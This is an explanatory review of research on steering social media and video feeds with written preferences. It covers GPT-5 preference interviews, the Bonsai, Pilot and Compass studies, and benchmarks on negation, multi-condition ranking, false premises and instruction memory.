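Platforms already collect one kind of stated preference through surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used these surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls their use in recommendations "far from pervasive". Both can be right, because the workshop brought together large companies, while the institute's examples include small services such as the non-profit Sparkable.

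Only a small share of users ever see a survey, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One company reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still be useful across millions of posts. Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content for 15 days in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

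Survey results can depend on the wording, since people may answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, they seldom choose anything below 4. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was linked to people staying longer, but other survey models weren't. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this point.

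Surveys have an advantage over instructions because people can react to a post in front of them instead of describing what they want in advance. A platform could use surveys to help set the control weight by giving different groups different weights and asking people in each group whether they wanted more posts like the ones they saw. Their answers would still be about single posts, so they may miss problems with the feed as a whole.

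Far fewer people state preferences without being asked. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. The rest aren't necessarily content. According to a Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Inertia probably affects both figures, and neither clearly measures what people prefer.

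Even rare feedback can improve a feed. Facebook found that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it trained a model on signals such as tapping the "X" on a post and used the model in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Written instructions might help in the same way, because a ranker could learn from the few people who write them and apply what it learned to others with similar tastes. The ranker would still be inferring what those others want, but from instructions they didn't write.

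Most of this evidence comes from company staff and leaked internal documents, so outsiders can't check much of it. Many of the paper's authors also worked for the platforms it describes. Their early 2024 discussion of written requests was openly speculative. Some participants thought a language model could give people a flexible way to say what they wanted, but they doubted that many would write whole sentences when so few used a button. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Shape Your Feed. People who rarely use its controls mostly get the ordinary ranking, whatever the control weight.

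## Can people say what they want, and keep saying it?

Someone who is willing to write an instruction still has to work out what to put in it. A viewer who asks for "more bicycle repair, no racing" may not think to exclude advertisements for repair stands until they fill her feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "articulation gap" for the difference between what people want from a feed and what they manage to write down. They consider it a major reason custom feeds aren't more common, even though software can now build them.

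### Why first requests fall short

Popowski and colleagues take their explanations mostly from psychology and design research. One is the planning fallacy, in which people plan for everything to go well and overlook what could go wrong. A person who asks for funny posts imagines posts that make her laugh, so she doesn't rule out the ones that won't. Participants in their study were glad to be spared flag burning, self-promotion and "a dog being sick", which they hadn't thought to exclude at first.

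People also tend to believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step, which is known as the illusion of explanatory depth. "Informative news" feels like a complete instruction until someone asks which region it should cover and whether opinion pieces count.

Habit may also be part of the reason people describe topics and leave out tone, purpose and anything they want to avoid, since most are used to feeds that sort posts by topic, keyword and popularity. Not everyone seems to have this habit. In logs from Bonsai, the Bluesky feed builder, El Malki and colleagues found that its 15 users built 36 feeds, of which 23 specified a format or type of media, 15 excluded or reduced something, and 12 set standards for quality or engagement. However, all but one of these users were academics, and Bonsai has a heading for things to limit, which may have reminded them to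 include some.

Finally, the person may not have decided what she wants. She may type "important news" because the phrase comes easily, without a settled idea of what makes news important. Librarians have long treated a reader's first question as provisional and asked follow-up questions to find out what the reader needs.

These causes call for different kinds of help. If the viewer forgot to mention advertisements, a reminder is enough. If she has never thought about how long a repair video should be, a question about length may create a preference she didn't have. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people often form preferences during the conversation.

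### An interview instead of a blank box

To close the gap, Popowski and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 interview people about the feed they wanted. People answer one question at a time, in three stages. The first stage covers what the feed is for, such as learning something or relaxing. The second covers topics, including borderline ones, and the third covers tone and other qualities of individual posts. Most questions come with examples. After each answer, the person marks the preference as "mildly preferred", "preferred" or "essential". At the end, GPT-5 turns the conversation into a written specification, which the person can correct.

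A broad filter uses the specification to remove excluded and irrelevant posts, and a second step rates the rest. The researchers separated the steps because, with a single prompt, posts that broke a topic rule could still get high ratings for meeting the other criteria.

They tested the interview on 400 regular X users in the United States. All of them first described a feed in their own words, with little guidance. About half then did the interview. The others wrote a second description after reading advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. Comparing the two groups tests whether a written checklist, which would be much cheaper than an interview, works as well.

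The system built two feeds for each person, one based on the first description and one based on the second description or the interview. Both drew from a fixed collection of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw the feeds side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

| Source of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
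| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Rewriting with written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Overall, people clearly preferred the second feed after the interview, but had no clear preference after rewriting their request. Many people who rewrote their request changed so little that they could hardly tell the two feeds apart. One said it was hard to know what to write, and another was afraid of "getting it wrong somehow".

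The improvement in individual posts was modest. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds from their first descriptions, and disliked 22% compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Participants who had been through it rated the feed from their own first description lower than the other group rated theirs. This complicates the result, because the interview may have changed people's standards as well as their feeds. Someone who has just told GPT-5 that news posts need a source link may mark down a feed without links, although she might not have noticed an hour earlier. Popowski and colleagues add that some people may have recognised the feed they had worked harder on and favoured it. They measured satisfaction only once,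 soon after the interview, so they couldn't tell whether people would still prefer the same feed a week later.

The interview took longer than rewriting, but both groups reported similar mental effort. The interviewed group felt slightly less frustrated (3.4 versus 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 20) and more successful (17.1 versus 15.1), though some complained that GPT-5 was slow to reply.

### What one question can change

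Popowski and colleagues describe three cases in which a single question made a large difference.

| First request | Question | Answer | Change to the specification | Participant's view of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts that inform, about current events and "my community" | Which city or region? | Northeast Ohio | Local weather, businesses, road work and events come first; national news needs a local effect | More relevant, with less politics |
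| Live scores, injuries, trades and analysis from "different sports" | Which sports or leagues? | American football, baseball, basketball and mixed martial arts leagues | Other sports are out | Liked it much more, because the first feed was mostly soccer |
| The Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners | Neutral wording, or some fan excitement? | Factual (essential) | Posts containing only opinion, hype or banter are out | More exact information, where the first feed had many opinions |

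The person in the first case meant something definite by "community", but a model couldn't know where they lived, and one question settled it. The request in the second case was for different sports, so the soccer posts weren't a mistake either. The third person had named only two teams and probably hadn't considered tone until GPT-5 asked.

### When more detail makes a feed worse

Almost three in ten of the interviewed participants preferred the feed from their own first description. Many of them found the interview feed repetitive and the other one broader or better balanced. One person asked for Star Wars in both versions but got more of it from the first. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the extra conditions had diluted the one that mattered most. The collection of posts was also small. If it had only a few Star Wars posts and the specification also asked for a certain tone and length,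 posts on other subjects could easily score just as well. A handful of participants got empty feeds.

The interview can also record preferences that people barely hold. Participants sometimes answered questions they didn't feel strongly about, and their answers became requirements in the specification. They often repeated GPT-5's suggestions or even pasted them in. In one case, a two-sentence request for unbiased, well-sourced news grew into a page of criteria with five levels of quality, which favoured news about the United States and penalised emojis, capital letters and too many statistics. The person may have wanted all of this, or may have agreed to some of it out of politeness.

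Asking people to rate the importance of each answer was meant to prevent this, but it didn't fully work because priorities depend on one another. A viewer might accept a long video only if it explains her exact brand of gear, and she can't express that by rating each answer on a three-point scale.

### Wishes that resist words

Some wishes are hard to express even with help. One Bonsai user tried to describe a feed that matched their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another wanted fewer posts in which somebody recommends a tool. These weren't exactly advertisements, and the user couldn't say what else they had in common. A third compared the problem to an American judge's remark that he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it.

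Bonsai users also had wishes they could put into words but didn't want to. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. Another said that everyone builds an echo chamber through their clicks anyway, but that writing the rules out "just feels bad". A system that learns only from written instructions will miss wishes like these, while one that learns from behaviour might pick them up.

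*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied what happens when people have several kinds of controls. Pilot is a version of Bluesky with tools for building a feed. In the first study, seven people used filters for keywords and authors, along with weights that moved matching posts up or down. One wanted less politics but couldn't find keywords that covered it, so they lowered the priority of certain authors instead. Another added "sci-fi" and then its spelling variants one by one.

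In the second study, ten people each tried three versions of Pilot in a session of about 75 minutes. The simplest had buttons to set how often to show posts like the current one. The middle version added filters, a visible list of the user's preferences, and written requests that a language model turned into rules. The fullest could also match posts by meaning, explain why a post had appeared, and undo changes. All three used the same ranking method.

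Several participants asked for a kind of post but got a keyword filter. One who asked for academic papers received the keyword "academic", which few papers contain. Another wanted opinion pieces but pointed out that they are rarely labeled as opinion. Matching posts by meaning helped with some of these problems. When one participant excluded a dietary term as a keyword, the feed emptied because the filter also removed useful posts that only mentioned the term. Switching the rule to match by meaning brought posts back.

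Six of the ten people wanted more variety, balance or novelty. One wanted the system to ignore them about 10% of the time. These wishes are easy to put into words, but Pilot's controls act on one post at a time, so they can't set the mix of the whole feed. Better interviews won't solve this problem, because people have already said what they want.

### Examples, rules, prompts and taps

A viewer who can recognise what she wants but can't describe it may do better by pointing at examples. Several Bonsai users asked for a way to do this. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues had already compared labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, which first appeared in 2024. El Malki and colleagues report that prompts did well because people could use them to produce a strong personal classifier quickly. Goyal and colleagues conclude from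 the same study that each method suits some situations better than others. The comparison is older than GPT-5 and the feed builders described here, so any advantage may now be larger or smaller.

A newer test shows how examples and descriptions can affect matching. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Participants labelled 408 preference-video pairs by whether the video was relevant to the preference. The researchers then used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to compare several ways of storing a preference.

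| What the system stored | Best F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| The preference's name, such as "cooking" | 0.762 |
| A list of subtopics that a language model wrote from the name | 0.675 |
| The name and one example video | 0.731 |
| The name and two example videos | 0.792 |

Having a language model elaborate on the name made the matches worse, mainly for broad preferences. It expanded "lifestyle" into subjects such as sleep hygiene and stress management, so the system matched videos that the person didn't care about. The interview in Popowski and colleagues' study also produced longer descriptions, but those were based on people's answers to questions, whereas the model here had to guess.

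Two examples helped a little, but one didn't. Only 92 of the 408 pairs were relevant, and the researchers chose the best cutoff for each method using the same pairs, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. Compass still writes the list of subtopics, because people can read and edit it.

Pilot's participants used different controls for different jobs. They tended to set the general direction first and make small corrections while reading.

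| Job | Control that suited it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacting to a post while reading | Button on the post | Doesn't record the reason |
| Choosing which part of a post matters | Clickable topics and keywords in the post | Needs a suitable post on the screen |
| Removing something completely | Filter | A keyword can remove too much or too little |
| Setting up a feed or making a big change | Written request, for some people | The model may choose the wrong words |

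Because reactions didn't include a reason, the system wrongly inferred why seven of the ten participants had reacted to a post. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and Pilot recorded a dislike of art and design. Clickable topics prevented some of these errors. For example, when a post was about both Elon Musk and podcasts, a participant could ask for less of one and more of the other.

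When every control was available, nine of the ten people used the buttons and only four wrote a request. Most had already got what they wanted in other ways. Some found it easier to write a rough sentence than to think of keywords, but one person felt more pressure "coming up with a word" than pressing plus or minus.

Four participants found one of Pilot's simpler versions more demanding than a fuller one, because they had to guess what an action would do and then fix the result. But the number who said the controls interfered with reading rose from one to three to five as Pilot added controls. These counts are only a rough guide to how other people would react, because everybody tried the simplest version first and most participants worked or studied in science or technology.

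### Why an instruction stops working

An instruction can lose its effect even if the viewer still agrees with every word. Suppose a ranker gives equal weight to match and engagement. A repair video scores 0.9 for match and 0.3 for engagement, an average of 0.6. A crash compilation scores 0.1 and 0.7, an average of 0.4. Over the next month, the viewer skips several repair lessons and watches crashes. The engagement score for repair falls to 0.1 and the one for crashes rises to 0.95, so the averages become 0.5 and 0.525. The crash compilation now ranks first, although the instruction and the control weight haven't changed.

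This kind of drift depends on how the feed works. Bonsai doesn't learn from its users' own clicks, so a late night of crash videos wouldn't change the ranking. Some users found this a relief, and one said they no longer had to worry that a like or a reply would be "detrimental" to what they saw later. But their instructions could still go out of date when their interests changed.

In either kind of feed, somebody has to notice the problem and fix it. As the workshop participants in the previous section reported, few people use any ranking control beyond following accounts. Barua and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rarely discover settings outside the feed, and that even initially motivated users gradually forget to return to them. On platforms that support custom feeds, only a small fraction of users build one.

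Although Bonsai's users had volunteered for a study of feed building, they differed widely in how much upkeep they would do. Over a median of 11 days, four put in considerable effort and thought it was worth it. Five made minimal edits and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or started a new one. Effort seemed worthwhile for people who had used feed builders before or who badly wanted a particular feed.

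Five of Pilot's ten participants said curating didn't fit with why they opened a feed. One would close the tab and go to Reddit if curating started to feel like work. The stakes also mattered. Another participant would put a lot of effort into a feed of research papers but very little into one about travel or food.

Quick reactions can make the upkeep harder. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the work that builds up when stored rules and reactions no longer match what a person wants. One participant expected that pressing buttons while reading would spoil their feed, and that they would then repair it through the list of preferences every couple of days. Some commercial controls expire, which limits this debt but also removes instructions that people still want.

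### Asking people while they watch

The Compass extension is meant to reduce how much users have to remember. The user starts by naming something to see more of or avoid, and the extension writes a short description of it. While she scrolls, Compass checks each upcoming video against her preferences. If it can't determine whether a video counts as "bicycle repair", it prompts her to decide and uses the video as an example to update the description. If she dislikes a crash video, it may suggest a new preference to avoid crashes. It also periodically summarises what she has been watching.

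Compass can't change YouTube's ranker directly, so it produces the behavioural signals that the ranker learns from. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match something the user wants, the extension searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It also removes videos that match something the user wants to avoid.

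Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people. Eight used the full version, and seven used a version without the prompts, in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences. When someone added a preference, that version played and liked matching videos once, and did so again only if the person pressed a button. Participants could complete up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days.

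People in the Compass group refined their preferences 92 times in total, an average of 11.50 times each, while the other group made only one refinement, an average of 0.14. One person in the other group forgot that the system existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind".

The gap is partly due to the features each version offered. In the Compass group, 76 of the 92 refinements marked a video as a good or bad example, which the simpler version apparently didn't allow. Without those, the averages are 2.0 and 0.14. People did keep expressing what they wanted, but mostly by marking examples, and only ten of the refinements changed the wording of a preference.

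Participants also swiped past 72% of the 506 interactive notifications and gave usable feedback on only 16%. They responded more often when Compass reported low confidence about a video (34%) than when its confidence was high (9%), so asking only about uncertain cases could probably reduce interruptions without losing much feedback. Compass never asked about uncertain cases involving things people wanted to avoid, possibly because its threshold was too strict, so the study provides no evidence on whether such questions would improve exclusions.

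### Why Compass feeds had more wanted videos

In the Compass group, 49.3% of the videos people watched matched something they had asked to see, compared with 20.3% in the other group. A classifier, not the participants, judged the matches. In the test with labelled pairs, the same method found only 59% of the relevant videos, and about a fifth of those it marked as relevant weren't. The same classifier judged both groups' videos, but Compass had searched for videos using the same written preferences that the classifier checked. A dull video would still count as a match if it fit the words "bicycle repair".

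With so few people, the size of the difference is also very uncertain. A standard calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a range of about 10 to 48 percentage points. The researchers recruited participants from their own contacts, and all but one were aged 18 to 24. Participants used desktop computers, received $80 and agreed not to watch YouTube on the same account outside the sessions. The study doesn't show whether people would keep answering the prompts for months, or while using a phone in a queue.

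The study doesn't show much drift either. In the group without continuous support, the share of wanted videos rose by about six percentage points per session. Part of that rise may have come from participants adding preferences, which let more videos count as a match. The share might have fallen over a longer period, or if people had watched their usual videos between sessions.

The gain in wanted videos probably came mostly from the automatic actions. Both groups created about the same number of preferences, between ten and eleven each, but Compass ran an average of 21.5 background simulations per person, compared with 5.9 in the other group, and inserted 107 videos directly. Barua and colleagues also attribute the gain largely to the simulations. The timing fits this explanation, because Compass feeds already contained many wanted videos in the first session, before people could have made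 many refinements, and the share didn't grow after that.

The two versions differed in several ways, so the study can't separate the effects of the prompts from those of the simulations. Doing that would require a third group with automatic simulations but no prompts. If that group's feeds contained just as many wanted videos, people might seldom need to repeat an instruction, as long as the software kept acting on it.

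## Where do systems misread instructions?

A model can misread a clear instruction that is still in effect and give the viewer the wrong feed. Much of the evidence comes from document search, a similar task in which a model ranks documents for a request that includes conditions.

### Negation and exclusion

Suppose someone asks for a film "like *Her* but not about AI". *Her* is about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, so both halves of the request relate to AI. A two-encoder model turns the whole request into one embedding, which will probably be close to those of other films about AI.

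*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) measured how often embedding models retrieve documents about a subject the user asked to exclude. It used 3,452 requests from the ExcluIR benchmark, including one for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". For each request, the collection of 90,406 documents contains one right document and one about the excluded subject. Four embedding models put the right document in their top five about 94% of the time, but they also put the one about the excluded subject there 73% to 89% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

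E-SENS reduces the problem by handling the exclusion separately. A language model writes a short query for the unwanted subject, and the system subtracts each document's similarity to it:

score(d) = s(d,q) − β · s(d,q_trap)

In this formula, s(d,q) is the similarity between document d and the original request, q_trap is the query for the unwanted subject, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.3, the trap reached the top five only 39% to 54% of the time, and the models found the right document almost as often as before. With β at 1, the trap appeared about 3% of the time (averaged over several list lengths), but the models found the right document only 78% to 84% of the time.

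The film request would be hard even for this method. In some of the failures that Kim and colleagues inspected, the right and trap documents were close together, as with adaptations. Films that resemble *Her* are also close to films about AI, so a strong penalty on AI films could remove most of the films like *Her*. A better system would work out what else the person liked about *Her*, perhaps its loneliness or its romance, and search for that.

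Models have improved at handling negation since the 2023 benchmark NevIR. The benchmark pairs two nearly identical documents with two questions, each of which matches a different document. A model that ignores "not" ranks the documents the same way for both questions, so it gets one right and one wrong. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) repeated the test and found that newer models, including language models that rank a whole list of candidates, handled negation better. It also points out that people can exclude things without "no" or "not", as in "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"

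Posts can contain negation too. A video titled "Why I don't race any more" mentions racing but may suit a viewer who is tired of races. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested search systems on a benchmark with added documents that support negated claims. A score for how well the top 20 results covered the relevant points fell by about 17% for a keyword method and by 22% and 25% for two embedding models. This suggests that a request can fail even when the system interprets it correctly, if the post contains negation.

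### Scope

Even an instruction as simple as "no politics" can be ambiguous. Whether it covers a post about a school budget depends on what the person means by politics.

| Post | Parties and elections | Anything a government decides | Angry political arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News report on cuts to a school's music budget | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Opening hours of polling stations | Remove | Remove | Keep |
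| Neighbours trading insults over the school budget | Keep | Remove | Remove |

A parent who wrote "no politics" to get away from arguments probably still wants to know that the school is cutting music lessons. A classifier built on the middle definition would hide that news, and making it more accurate wouldn't help, because the error is in the definition. Asking the parent about two or three borderline posts and storing the answers with the instruction would probably help.

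Another scope error occurs when a page mentions the excluded subject only in passing. Kim and colleagues found that their penalty pushed down some relevant pages for this reason, such as a film page that listed an excluded actor. In a feed, "no racing" could remove a repair tutorial because the mechanic says that the bicycle belongs to a racer. The penalty applies to the whole document, so it can't distinguish a page about racing from one that mentions it in one sentence. Kim and colleagues suggest checking individual passages, which would take more computation.

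### "Less" read as "none"

Someone who asks for fewer posts about racing presumably still wants to see some. Bonsai offered a "show less often" setting, but its ranking prompt instructed the model to leave out most of the posts the setting applied to.

*CoNRec* (2026), which describes a method for predicting what people will dislike, similarly argues that existing platforms often suppress too much when they completely block categories a user once disliked. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) proposes having a language model separate soft constraints from hard ones and give them different weights. The proposal is sensible, but the paper doesn't test how well models would make the distinction.

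Even a system that treats "less" as a soft constraint may be unable to carry out the instruction by lowering scores. Suppose a feed has ten places. Six go to posts that score above 0.75, and four go to racing posts that score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. The next posts in line all score 0.60.

| Penalty on racing posts | Racing scores after the penalty | Racing posts shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 to 0.73 | 4 |
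| 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.64 | 4 |
| 0.14 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0 |

The smaller penalty doesn't change how many racing posts the viewer sees, while the larger one removes them all. A penalty between the two could leave one or two today, but tomorrow's candidates will have different scores. To reliably halve the number of racing posts, the system has to count those it has already chosen.

### Tone, audience and quality

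Some requests have little to do with topic. Carroll and colleagues give the example "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine", which could apply to posts about almost anything. The model has to assess tone, and it also needs information about the person's own views. Without that information, it may interpret "different" as different from the average user.

Models that rank documents tend to be much better at judging a document's topic than its other qualities, because developers usually train them to judge topical relevance. FollowIR, a 2024 benchmark, showed that search models largely ignored instructions that changed what counted as relevant. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Musaddiq, 2026) reports results on InfoSearch, a later benchmark that tests six kinds of condition. Each request comes in three versions: without the condition, with it, and with its opposite.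 A model gets credit when the right documents move up for the condition and down for its opposite, so it can't do well just by always favouring, say, pages for beginners.

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ranked whole lists of candidates, with DMReranker, a system that Ahmed and Musaddiq built from smaller models. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means the instruction moved the ranking in the wrong direction.

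| Condition | GPT-4o | DMReranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains or avoids a term | 63.0 | 58.3 |
| Language | 53.1 | 46.7 |
| Source, such as official pages | 45.2 | 65.2 |
| Format | 21.9 | 45.3 |
| Length | 10.2 | 37.9 |
| Audience, such as beginners | 7.4 | 52.1 |
| Average | 33.5 | 50.9 |

GPT-4o handled conditions about particular words well, but its results barely changed with the intended audience. DMReranker's model for judging documents has only 9 billion parameters, yet it did far better on audience because the system used a direct question about who each document was for. So part of the problem seems to be how developers pose the question. However, Ahmed and Musaddiq wrote their questions with these six conditions in mind and took GPT-4o's scores from the original InfoSearch paper. GPT-4o is also now an old model, and the benchmark doesn't test tone, humour or respectfulness,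 which may be harder to judge than audience.

People who write posts can also word them to influence a model that reads them.

### Several conditions at once

Requests to a feed often combine conditions, such as "bicycle repair for beginners, under five minutes". DMReranker uses a language model to split such a request into a topic and a list of rules, and a second pass removes any rule that the request doesn't support. The judging model then estimates the probability that a document fits the topic and the probability that it satisfies each rule, and the system multiplies these probabilities. In the invented example below, multiplying gives a different result from averaging.

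| Video | About repair | For beginners | Under five minutes | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's quick fix | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Simple beginner's guide | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The expert's video ranks first when the scores are averaged but not when they are multiplied because, as in Instagram's formula, multiplying means that high scores elsewhere do little to make up for one clear failure. For the same reason, if the first model invents a rule, multiplying can push the best post in the collection far down the ranking, whereas a missed rule only leaves an ordinary ranking by topic.

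Ahmed and Musaddiq tested whether splitting helps by giving the same judging model 300 requests in two forms. The model scored 32.9 on the measure in the earlier table when asked one question about the whole request, and 47.6 when the request was split. Most of the gain came from audience and format. The single question did better on source, although the samples for individual conditions were small. InfoSearch tests its six conditions separately, so this is better evidence about requests with a topic and one condition than about requests with four or five conditions.

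On a stricter measure, the single question scored 37.0 and splitting scored 20.3. That measure also requires the right document's own score to rise when the condition is added. Splitting rarely meets this requirement because it multiplies scores, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't raise a score. The right document moves up only because the others' scores fall further. When Ahmed and Musaddiq used positions instead of raw scores, splitting scored 67.0 and the single question scored 52.0.

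Adding detail to an instruction can weaken its effect on a feed, because feeds usually combine the match score with an engagement score. The raw match scores then affect the ranking, whereas only their order would matter if they ranked the results alone. Suppose a repair video has a match score of 0.9 for topic and an engagement score of 0.3, weighted equally. Its final score is 0.60. If the viewer adds two conditions and the model is 80% sure that the video meets each, the match score falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58, and the final score to 0.44. A crash compilation with a match score of 0 and an engagement score of 0.9 gets 0.45 both times, so it now ranks above the repair video. The system can avoid this by rescaling the match scores before combining them.

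*RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services. In a sample of 68,096 requests and responses, 53% of the requests combined several conditions. It also includes 19,456 pairs of a request and an item, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labeled for relevance following the pattern of 2,000 human judgments. In 41% of the pairs, the item was in the right category but failed at least one important condition, such as price or location. Only 37% met every condition. The dataset was built for training and testing models, so these proportions may differ from the failure rate that Meituan's users experience, but they suggest that checking the category alone would miss many of the errors.

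### False and impossible premises

An instruction can be clear but impossible to carry out, like the Bonsai user's request for people nearby. It can also rest on a false belief, as when a viewer asks for a channel's new series and the channel has never made one. The system should point out the problem, because otherwise it has to ignore part of the request or make something up.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether language models detect such faults. Its 4,623 faulty requests cover films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. Two language models wrote each faulty request by slightly altering a valid one, and the model under test also received information about the user and the available items. Three other runs of language models judged the answers. Their combined verdict on whether an answer had detected the fault agreed with human reviewers about 95% of the time.

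The 11 models detected an average of 51.5% of the faults. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 60.0%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst at 19.1%.

| Type of fault | Example | Average share detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | A weight bench that can "support my weight", with no weight given | 10.0% |
| Contradiction | A pocket-sized item that can also hold a half-gallon water jug | 62.9% |
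| Information the system lacks | An article that takes under three minutes to read, with no data on reading time | 76.8% |
| Request beyond the system's limits | Adding a bicycle light to the shopping cart | 67.2% |

The overall average depends heavily on the first type, the vague or incomplete requests that an interview could help with. Without those, the models detected about 68% of the faults. In a check with 400 valid requests, the models wrongly reported a fault in only 0.55% of their answers, so developers could probably make them more likely to report faults without annoying many users.

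For seven of the models, Chen and colleagues could also examine the reasoning that came before the answer. When the reasoning identified a fault, the final answer left it out 27% of the time, and 73% of the time when the fault was missing information. A feed's usual output is a list of posts, with no text where an objection could appear, so the app needs a place to show a message such as "We can't filter by distance".

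One kind of contradiction in RPCBench needs different treatment in a feed. The benchmark counts it as a fault when a person claims never to have been interested in political news but has a history full of it. The claim is false, so an assistant may be right to question it. But someone who tells a feed "I'm not interested in politics" may be describing what they want from now on. A system that treated every conflict with past behaviour as a mistake would challenge people for using instructions to change their feeds.

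RPCBench contains only English requests, so its results may not carry over to other languages. Turkish, for example, usually negates a verb with a suffix inside the word, so a model that handles the English "not" well could still miss a Turkish exclusion. InfoSearch has a language condition, but it tests whether a model can find documents in the language the user asked for.

### Old and new instructions

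Instructions can also conflict over time, as when a viewer who wrote "no racing" later asks for Tour de France highlights. If the system always follows the newest instruction, she may get races all year, but she misses the highlights if it always follows the stricter one. A system that stores the date and scope of each instruction could show her the highlights and then go back to excluding races.

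*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep following instructions over time. The researchers, mostly from Meta and the University of Pennsylvania, created 200 simulated users from anonymised records of social media activity. In one task, a user tags an AI assistant under a post and asks for more or less of something. The model must then rank posts to match that request 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days later.

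Eight combinations of model and memory scored between 72.6 and 77.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives more credit for putting the right posts near the top. These scores are fairly good, but a 75 doesn't mean that a model followed three-quarters of the requests. The researchers don't report the three intervals separately, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models followed instructions less well as the week went on.

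The choice of memory made little difference on this task. GPT-5.5 scored 77.5 with the user's entire history, which took about 316,000 tokens per request, and 75.6 with a short written summary of it, which took about 4,300. A platform could accept the slightly lower score much more easily than the extra tokens.

It was harder for the models to stop using an interest once it had ended. In another task, they answered questions after a temporary interest, such as planning a cruise, was over, and they still relied on it in 26% to 51% of cases. GPT-5.5 had both the best result, with the written summary, and the worst, with Mem0, a tool that stores short facts and retrieves those most similar to the current question. A fact about cruises is still similar to a question about holidays after the cruise is over, so a search by similarity needs a separate check on dates. This task tested expired interests,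 which are simpler than conflicting instructions.

Summaries can also lose instructions that should be kept. Jiang and colleagues had models update their summaries as they read through a user's history, and each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines. At the standard length limit, 83% of the facts remained in some form. Doubling the limit raised this to 91%, and halving it lowered it to 63%. If a preference profile works the same way, "no racing" could disappear after enough updates without anyone deleting it. Storing exclusions in a separate list that the model can't rewrite would prevent that.

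### Requests about the whole feed

A request for "half local news, half sport" describes the list as a whole. If a model scores posts one at a time, every local story and every match report fits the request equally well. Engagement scores then decide the order, so a keen football fan may get 20 posts about football.

If a user wants ten sports posts in a feed of 20, an eleventh is one too many, but the same post would be welcome if the feed had only nine other sports posts. Its value depends on what else is in the feed, and a score calculated for the post alone can't include that, so a better model wouldn't fix the problem.

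List-level selection compares whole lists. One way is to add up the scores of the posts and subtract a penalty for missing the target:

value(S) = Σ s(i) − λ Σ |n_g − t_g|

Here S is a possible list and s(i) is the score of post i. For each group g, such as sport, n_g is the number of posts in the list and t_g is the number the person asked for. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a wrong mix. Suppose the feed has four places, the best sports posts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the best local stories score 0.5 and 0.4.

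| List | Sum of scores | Distance from two of each | Value at λ = 0.1 | Value at λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four sport | 3.0 | 4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Three sport, one local | 2.9 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Two sport, two local | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

At λ = 0.1, the list with three sports posts still scores highest, so the person doesn't get an even split until λ is raised to 0.2, where the balanced list scores highest. The platform therefore has to choose a different weight or treat the split as a fixed rule.

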